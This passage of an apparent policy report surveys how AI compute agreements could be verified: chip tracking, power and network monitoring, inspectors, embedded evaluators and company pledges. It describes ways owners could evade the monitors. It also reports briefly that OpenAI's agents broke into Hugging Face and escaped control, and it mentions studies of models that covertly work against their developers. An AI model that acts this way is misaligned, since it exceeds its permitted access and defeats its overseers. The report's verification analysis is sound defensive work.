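A serial number alone proves little, because labels can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already sent to China. They recommend checking that equipment works, and say a stronger test would be to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

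Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that would not require a site visit. The verifier would pick chips from a register and ask the owner to send them to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would lose little, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One American centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. The check suits reassurance particularly well because a government could show that its declared chips were in the country without saying which buildings held them. It would not detect chips that were left off the register.

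Sealed enclosures would make it harder to tamper with chips between checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a box containing an AI chip and a second processor that can record and authenticate what the chip does. If someone tried to open the box, it would erase the secret keys and could also be set to destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, while a guarantee about future use needs one that disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

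The simpler version is probably safer between rivals, because a saboteur who learned how to trigger the destructive version could disable a data centre without bombing it. Baker and colleagues advise similar caution about any check that can also stop a chip from working, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

### Checking where chips are

A chip's reply time can also show roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of it. Using several servers can narrow the area further.

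Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of estimating a chip's location from its reply time as high, and report that a basic version has worked on the H100. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. Connections faster than the verifier expects could also make it seem closer, although no signal can travel faster than light. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone will extract a chip's key, which would let another device reply in its place.

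The method works only while a chip is connected to a network. A project that kept its most important data centre offline for security would have to make an exception to take part, and that might be the site its rival most wanted to locate. For ordinary sites the check could be fairly safe, because it can show that a chip is in the right country while revealing only its general location.

American politicians want to use tracking technology to stop chip smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking measures in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, said Nvidia staff had told him the company could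 track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, so the evidence is one politician's account of a conversation.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose location messages, on-site audits or another method.

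The act would do little to reassure China, because it covers only chips that leave the United States and gives the information to American officials. For both countries to use the system, each would need to run some of the servers, or they would need to agree on a third party to run them. Chips in the United States would also have to respond to the servers.

### Monitoring a site's connections and power

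A verifier that knows how many chips a site has must still find out what they are doing. One approach is to monitor the data that enters and leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data.

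Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on the site's traffic, which is useful because large data centres handle so much of it.

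The two sides would not have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters would let the owner see everything the device sent to the verifier and confirm that only hashes had left. But someone would have to guard the whole site to make sure no cable bypassed the device. More importantly, the design makes it hard to send out the results of secret work but does not detect the work itself. AI systems could design and train a successor inside the building, and the owner might not need to move it out. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further monitors for the connections between chips.

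Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A site might have fast links within groups of 128 chips and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model across the site. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits would also make it hard to train declared models, so they would suit a site that a government says only serves customers.

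Power use can also reveal training. When thousands of chips train one model, they usually compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the owner's control could detect this pattern. They used simulated data centres because they had no measurements from a real one. With two or more readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

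They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only an extreme form of one worked. It hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but over a day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If large runs behave the same way, the owner could still use the unexplained 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example to hide a run, but only one equivalent to about 0.3 to 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of undisguised training.

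This kind of meter detects a regular cycle, so work other than training also triggers it if the rhythm is similar. The simulation also assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter would not smooth out the rhythm.

Measurements of individual chips provide more detail. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. The approach relies on hardware that stops the owner from faking the readings.

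Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

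At that false-alarm rate, 100 probes in a real data centre would produce about 11 false alarms an hour. But a large training run would set off many probes at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms. The test used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and no one tried to adapt the disguises to beat the detector.

The recordings of permitted work are the method's weak point. If they leave out some permitted work, the detector raises constant alarms and the verifier knows that something is wrong. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, even a small amount of training can teach the detector to accept it, and the detector will later miss training without any sign of trouble. The verifier therefore needs to be sure of what the chip is doing during the recording, which is the problem the detector is supposed to solve.

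For chips that an owner says are idle, Belfield describes a simpler check based on Shavit's work. An auditor sends a task to a random chip, and if the answer is late, the chip may be busy with something else. The check shows whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. It would have to be done while the chip is supposed to be idle, because it can't be done afterward.

### Re-running part of a declared run

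An owner could also exaggerate the size of a declared run to hide other work done on the same chips. To guard against this, the developer would save the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. The verifier would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved state and check whether it reached the next one.

Repeating a calculation will rarely give exactly the same result, because different chips and software round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check a cloud company's work. The company records a hash of each stage, and the customer repeats selected stages on secured hardware. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records, while the repeated results have to match the company's only within a set tolerance.

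A verifier could catch a large false declaration with little computation. Suppose the owner in the earlier example declared 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but used only 4 × 10²⁶, and that the records divide the run into 100,000 equal parts. A fifth of those parts would be false. If the verifier re-ran 20 parts chosen at random, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one false part, and the work would take 1,000 chips about three days. Storage would be a bigger burden, because the developer would have to keep every saved state until the verifier had chosen. Each state of a trillion-parameter model would take up terabytes, and 100,000 of them would fill hundreds of petabytes. Saving states less often would reduce the storage but lengthen each re-run.

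The arithmetic holds only if re-running a false part always exposes it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass the test dishonestly is an open problem. The two states would also need a computing cluster that both trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A successful re-run shows that the declared work happened, but it does not rule out undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine re-runs with sensors such as power meters, so that the verifier could compare the declared work with an independent estimate of all the work done at the site.

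### How soon governments could use these checks

The methods that need the least new technology are also the easiest to fool. The table gives their state at the end of 2026 and what is known about their cost.

| Check | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Auditors could start with existing records | Mostly staff time |
| Counting serial numbers | Export inspectors already do this | Staff and travel |
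| Location by response time | Basic prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Sealed enclosures | Design | Under two years to develop and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Network recording | Design | A small engineering team for a few months to build a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues) |
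| Power measurement | Tests on one chip and in simulation | Simple meters, or a probe for each monitored chip |
| Partial re-running | Protocols, but no cluster that rival states share | A trusted cluster and a great deal of storage |

The cost figures for location checks cover a commercial system for exported chips. The system would cost more if it had to withstand a determined government or needed servers run by both sides.

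Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that owners could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to need less preparation. Scher and Thiergart are a little more optimistic about the near term, because access to buildings can often make up for missing technology. An agreement made soon would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors, and the host would have to keep them from learning its secrets.

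### What the sum leaves out

Compute accounting covers only the chips a verifier knows about. A hidden site with 20,000 chips could do as much work in 180 days as the chips in the example could do in the 35 unexplained days. At the earlier figure of 1.74 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 35 MW, well below the size Epoch AI mostly looks for. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a careful cheat will exploit that part. So better monitoring of declared sites could push secret work into undeclared ones.

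Scher and Thiergart also warn that a government breaking an agreement could spread a training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so verifiers might have to watch even fairly small data centres. The power-meter method was built to detect chips working in step at a single site, and a dispersed run might not produce the same pattern.

A rival may be worried about inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, rather than training. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems would spend much of their time writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results, all of which is inference. The 2026 detectors treat inference as permitted work, so they might detect the training of a successor but not the months of automated research before it. Companies would find a limit on inference difficult to accept because they also use it to serve customers.

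Better algorithms slowly weaken any limit set in FLOP. If improvements halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold back a particular ability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

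Declared compute shows what a project cannot do more reliably than what it is doing. A project with few chips is unlikely to train the largest models, however ambitious its government is.

Whether that is enough to reassure a rival depends on why it is afraid. The rival in the earlier example was torn between a 0.1 and a 0.5 chance of a decisive advantage. If it linked the higher figure to a large hidden stock of chips, and good checks cut the likelihood of such a stock to one in ten, its estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.14 and its feared loss from 120 to 56. Even if the declaration raised the chance of a successful attack from 0.4 to 0.8, attacking would be worth only about 45, less than its cost of 50.

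If the rival was mainly afraid of a new algorithm or a recursion, the same checks might lower its estimate only to 0.2. Its feared loss would then be 80 and an attack would be worth 64, giving it a reason to attack that it did not have before the declaration.

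## Technical studies of inspectors at data centres and the protection of secrets

Checks on training compute depend on people at the site, who can see things the host wants to hide while they check meters or racks. Researchers who design inspections therefore have to decide what inspectors may see, touch and take away.

### What inspectors would do

Inspectors would begin by checking the building for rooms, power lines and network cables that are missing from its plans, preferably before the chips arrive. If the supply could carry 150 MW and the declared chips needed only 100 MW, they would ask what the extra capacity was for. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect inspectors to be crucial in confirming that buildings and hardware comply with an agreement, at the start and periodically afterwards.

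In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's study, inspectors count a data centre's chips, examine them for tampering and audit the site's security. Marking a chip so that nobody can swap it unnoticed may be simple. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter. One inspector photographs the glitter's random pattern, and a later inspector checks that it still matches.

At a minute per chip, ten inspectors working eight hours a day would need three weeks to check 100,000 chips. One inspector could check a random sample of 300 in five hours and, if the owner had removed or swapped 1 per cent of the chips, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Harack and colleagues think it infeasible to inspect every chip often. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware once, re-check small parts of it after repairs or when the other side raises a suspicion, and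 make random checks of activities that can be examined only on site.

After the first count, inspectors would routinely watch camera recordings, check that nobody had opened the monitoring devices, and report broken seals or unexplained deliveries. Repairs would add to this work. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald report, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so someone would have to break a seal more than once a day on average.

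Harack and colleagues use a different word, "assessor", for a person who judges compliance from code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. An assessor learns far more than someone who counts chips, so an agreement could give the two jobs to different people and allow far fewer assessors than chip counters.

### Visits or permanent presence

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it exposes |
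|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits | Missing chips, altered buildings, broken seals | Little, because the host has time to prepare |
| Visits at short notice | Also anything that takes longer to hide than the notice allows | Whatever the host can't cover in time |
| Permanent presence | Also removals, repairs and tampering as they happen | Daily routines, staff, security habits and busy periods |

Inspectors are least likely to catch short projects. If they visited on four random days a year and always recognised a forbidden training run in progress, they would have a 68 per cent chance of catching a run that lasted 90 days, but less than 15 per cent for one that lasted two weeks. Monthly visits would raise the chance of catching the two-week run only to 37 per cent. If an intelligence recursion could finish in weeks, as Abecassis fears, inspectors who relied on visits alone would probably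 miss it.

How much notice inspectors give also matters, because an owner needs days to move 10,000 chips but only minutes to stop a program. Notice of 24 hours may be short enough for checking hardware but far too long for checking software. Visits therefore work best alongside records that the owner cannot rewrite.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring of indicators such as power use and chip exports, with visits when something looks wrong.

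They would also let certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically. States have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, and the suspects in an AI agreement would be great powers themselves. An automatic trigger would spare a government from making the accusation, but a false alarm could send inspectors to a sensitive site for no reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues warn that a state might use the right to demand an inspection to enter a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

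Resident observers would see repairs as they happened and could look into an alarm within minutes. They would also learn when shifts change, which doors the guards neglect and when the site is busiest. Such knowledge made UNSCOM's work in Iraq useful to American planners. Residents would give some protection against bombing, because a rival that bombed the site would endanger its own people. The rival could recall them first, as UN inspectors left Iraq shortly before the bombing of December 1998, but their departure would warn the host. Residents give no such protection against a cyberattack, and one of them might help to carry it out.

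### Whose inspectors?

In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, states inspected each other under 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms. Multilateral treaties used the staff of an international organisation 47 per cent of the time. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably rely on American and Chinese inspectors. Each government would trust its own inspectors more than those of a neutral body, but would also fear the other government's inspectors more than neutral ones.

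Under the 2025 draft treaty, a joint technical body would verify compliance, and its staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. The United States and China would also each run their own verification, building on their intelligence services and using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. This would make the findings easier to believe, but it would also give that information to the agencies that would plan any sabotage. The secrecy of the technical body's staff would therefore protect a host much better against commercial rivals than against the other government.

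An AI project could also learn secrets by hiring inspectors who had seen its competitors' work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. People qualified to inspect an AI project would therefore have good reason to work for one instead.

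### The secrets and their protections

Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that a person using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive by walking through a data centre. Visitors would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what they came to check, but they could not copy a model's weights by looking at a rack. This is a good answer to the fear of theft but a weaker one to the fear of sabotage, because the layout and connections would be valuable to an attacker.

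| Secret | How an inspection could reveal it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A monitoring device copies them, or a verifier needs them to re-run training | Re-run work only in a jointly secured data centre |
| Algorithms | Assessors read the code | An automated check that returns only a verdict |
| Customer data | A device records network traffic | The owner keeps the data and hands over hashes |
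| Chip and rack layout | Visitors see or photograph it | Covers, escorts and a ban on cameras |
| Security weaknesses | Visitors notice them, or audit security | Escorted routes, and audits that report only pass or fail |

Security weaknesses may be the most dangerous secret in the table. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. An honest audit would have given a rival's inspectors a list of ways to break in. A government that wanted reassurance about the theft of model weights could ask the host country's own security agency to do the audit, but it would then have to trust that agency.

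Governments can reduce what they need to hide by building AI data centres away from weapons and other sensitive equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. But a site devoted to one advanced project is easier to single out. One of their research ideas might avoid this problem. Inspectors would examine a data centre built inside a shipping container, fit it with monitoring equipment and let the owner move it to an undisclosed place. The rival would know what the container held but not where it was. Nobody has yet worked out how to monitor a container while keeping its location secret.

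Where inspectors would see only less sensitive things, managed access like that used at chemical plants should be enough. The host could cover equipment, search inspectors for electronics and let them choose which racks to uncover.

Information that the owner must share needs stronger protection. Cryptographic commitments, such as the hashes in Cankaya and colleagues' design, let the verifier choose a few records to check later. Because the commitments already fix what the records contain, the owner can wait to reveal any of them until the run has ended and its timing no longer helps an attacker. Harack and colleagues treat the length of that delay as a matter for governments to negotiate, and a rival afraid of a recursion would want it to be short.

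The chosen records still contain secrets, so someone has to examine them without either government seeing them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. The owner sends in encrypted data, the verifier sends in its tests, and only the results come out. The location would be contentious, since the host state might seize the data centre if the agreement collapsed. The data centre would also hold material from both sides' most advanced projects, making it an attractive target for other countries' spies.

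### Equipment that neither spies nor lies

Like a warhead detector, a monitoring device in a data centre might spy on the host, or the host might have rigged it. In both cases, one remedy is to build identical devices and take one apart to inspect it.

Inspection works only if people can understand what they find inside. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. They therefore favour separate monitoring devices, which can use older chips that the two sides could make together or test thoroughly. These devices would do simple jobs like recording network traffic, and engineers might need only a few months of concentrated work to build and install them. New features inside AI chips would take years to spread and might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei.

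A strict limit on how much data a device can send protects the host's model weights even if the device is hostile. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up roughly a trillion bytes or more, so a device that could send only 1,000 bytes a day would need more than two million years to leak them. The limit does much less to protect algorithms, since 1,000 bytes is enough to describe a clever training method. To protect those, the host would need to confirm that only the agreed hashes left the site, which Cankaya and colleagues' optical splitters would allow.

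The inspector can use seals and cameras to confirm that the host has left the device alone, but not that the device works. To test that, the inspector could ask the host to run a known training job and check whether the device detects it.

Some AI chips already offer another method, called confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area, hides the data from everyone else and produces a signed statement of which program it ran. Harack and colleagues see confidential computing and network devices as the two main routes to private verification. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues add the problem of untrusted suppliers, since Chinese and American verifiers would each be relying on statements signed by the other country's chips.

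Using both routes at once would make cheating harder. If an owner had a 20 per cent chance of defeating each one, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of defeating both, provided the two could not fail for the same reason. Bribing the person who guards the whole site, for example, might defeat both.

### AI inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AI inspector that would return only a verdict. It could in principle judge things that a power meter can't detect, such as whether a training run is meant to produce an automated AI researcher. Scher and Thiergart think that a system both sides trusted could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI.

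One yes-or-no verdict reveals very little, but twenty can single out one possibility among a million. A government that could ask unlimited questions might therefore slowly extract a secret. An agreement would have to specify the questions and limit their number.

Harack and colleagues want each government to keep some of its tests secret, because developers could otherwise prepare their models to pass. But the host would then have to let a program it had never read examine its most valuable model. The neutral data centre would confine the program, and the two sides could use further tests to show that the secret ones did what their owner claimed. Harack and colleagues accept that such proofs can never be perfect.

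The best evidence about using AIs as inspectors comes from an investigation in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

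These agents were not purpose-built inspectors, and people could check what they wrote. An inspector that returned only a verdict would hide the kind of reasoning that let Greenblatt notice the mistakes. A government accused of cheating would demand to see the grounds for the accusation, and showing them might reveal the secret. As one solution, Harack and colleagues suggest automating routine checks and using human assessors only in the rare cases where the result is ambiguous.

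### How ready the methods are

The three main studies agree that governments could start with people and add technology later. They disagree about how much the people could achieve.

| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available soon | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Visits, chip counts, cameras | Inspections and other checks that rely on people |
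| Technical checks | Owners could probably evade them until research makes substantial progress | Most need years of research | Possible within a few years, given serious effort |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Easy to start, but of unclear effectiveness | Likely to be effective | Severely limited when the stakes are high |

Researchers disagree about how useful interviews are when the host can control whom inspectors meet. Scher and Thiergart base their case for interviews on the long record of such methods. Harack and colleagues reply that a government with something to hide would keep witnesses away from inspectors, or employ only loyal people on the secret work. Baker and colleagues take a middle position, since much depends on how many people know the secret and how well they lie. A whistleblower is more likely to expose a secret project that needs hundreds of engineers than one run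 mostly by AI systems, so interviews may become less effective just as recursive self-improvement begins.

Harack and colleagues also disagree with Vaynman and Volpe, who argued that inspectors could not verify AI without learning too much. They say Vaynman and Volpe did not examine technologies that protect privacy. If those technologies work, a host could prove a great deal while revealing very little, and the dead zone would shrink. But Harack and colleagues classed rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable in 2025, and their forecast assumed up to five years of serious effort. The 2026 tests of power monitoring, on single chips and in simulation, are a small part of that effort.

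Inexpensive experiments could settle some of the disagreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks. A company could host such an exercise at an ordinary data centre without a treaty.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Nobody yet inspects AI data centres on behalf of a rival state. The nearest existing practice is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access who works inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

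Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, which nobody can test by questioning a model from outside. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators will achieve little if they lack resources or if companies ignore their findings.

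Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

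OpenAI signed up four groups, which it named in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
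| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics thought OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators fell well short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, Transluce could use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved beforehand. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to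 other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them without being legally required to, but also concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

The rules on publication resemble managed access. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work essential. It is a good rule for any inspector, because it at least lets readers see where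 the gaps are.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic denied that this described all of its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. The companies were also discussing whether their staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone from working inside two companies at once. Hosts of arms inspectors took similar precautions.

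It is harder to ensure that evaluators are independent when the company they assess chooses and pays them. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company. But Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that Accenture does not appear to meet.

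By early December the arrangements were only a few weeks old, and an assessment that began in mid-November would run until March. It was too early to tell whether a company would let an evaluator publish something that seriously damaged it.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

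Unlike evaluators under contract, the Commission is independent of the companies, and it can examine both American and Chinese developers if they offer their models in the EU. But its job is to check whether models comply with European law, and it has no mandate to count a country's chips or look for secret projects. The AI Act also excludes military systems.

### Why a rival learns less than the public

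Americans who worry that a company is cutting corners on safety can take some comfort from METR's presence. METR's reputation depends on finding problems, and journalists, courts and former employees can expose a report that hides them. Chinese officials have less reason to trust the same report. The company chose the evaluators, most of them are American, and Chinese officials can't check any evidence that the company removed. They might also suspect that the American government had asked for further omissions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated, but no such body takes part here.

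The evaluators study particular models at particular companies, while a rival wants to know about every project in the country, including any that the armed forces run. Even an excellent report on OpenAI's largest training run would not rule out a larger one elsewhere.

Evaluators' work does bear on the fear that a developer will lose control of its AI. In the earlier example, an attack cost the rival 50. The rival expected a loss of 45 from deliberate abuse, and a 10 per cent chance of an accident raised that to 75. Evaluators could prevent the attack only by persuading the rival that the chance of an accident was below about 1.7 per cent. Few honest reports could support that much confidence in late 2026, months after OpenAI's agents had escaped its control. A critical report might instead persuade a rival that the danger was greater than it had thought.

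A finding that a model reliably does what its developer wants will reassure people who fear an accident. But a government that fears American domination may be more alarmed by a perfectly obedient superintelligence than by an unreliable one, because Washington could use the obedient one with confidence.

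## Pledges and pauses by AI companies

Outside evaluators can report what a company is doing now, but a rival government also wants to know whether the company would hold back if it might lose the lead by doing so. Companies have made promises about this since 2018, and in 2026 competition made some of them harder to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage work on AGI would become a race with too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI later cited this clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as signs that its structure gave it good incentives.

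It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published in April, does not mention the clause, although he promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which describes a joint delay rather than one company stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June.

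Under the clause, OpenAI alone would judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious and close to success. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it expected "transformative AI systems" to have arrived by 2028, which roughly matches the clause's two-year period, and OpenAI has continued to compete with it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the Chinese government might not have welcomed the result. Merging the two strongest American projects would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it could also make the United States more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

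In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", which is closer to what a rival wants. Altman included a version of this promise in a 2026 document, but neither document defines undue concentration of power or sets a penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine years, dropping the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

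### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

The old pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few people noticed, and Anthropic did not correct the impression that its promise was unconditional.

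Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause.

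Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also regret losing the signal of an actual pause, which would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. Still, they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk.

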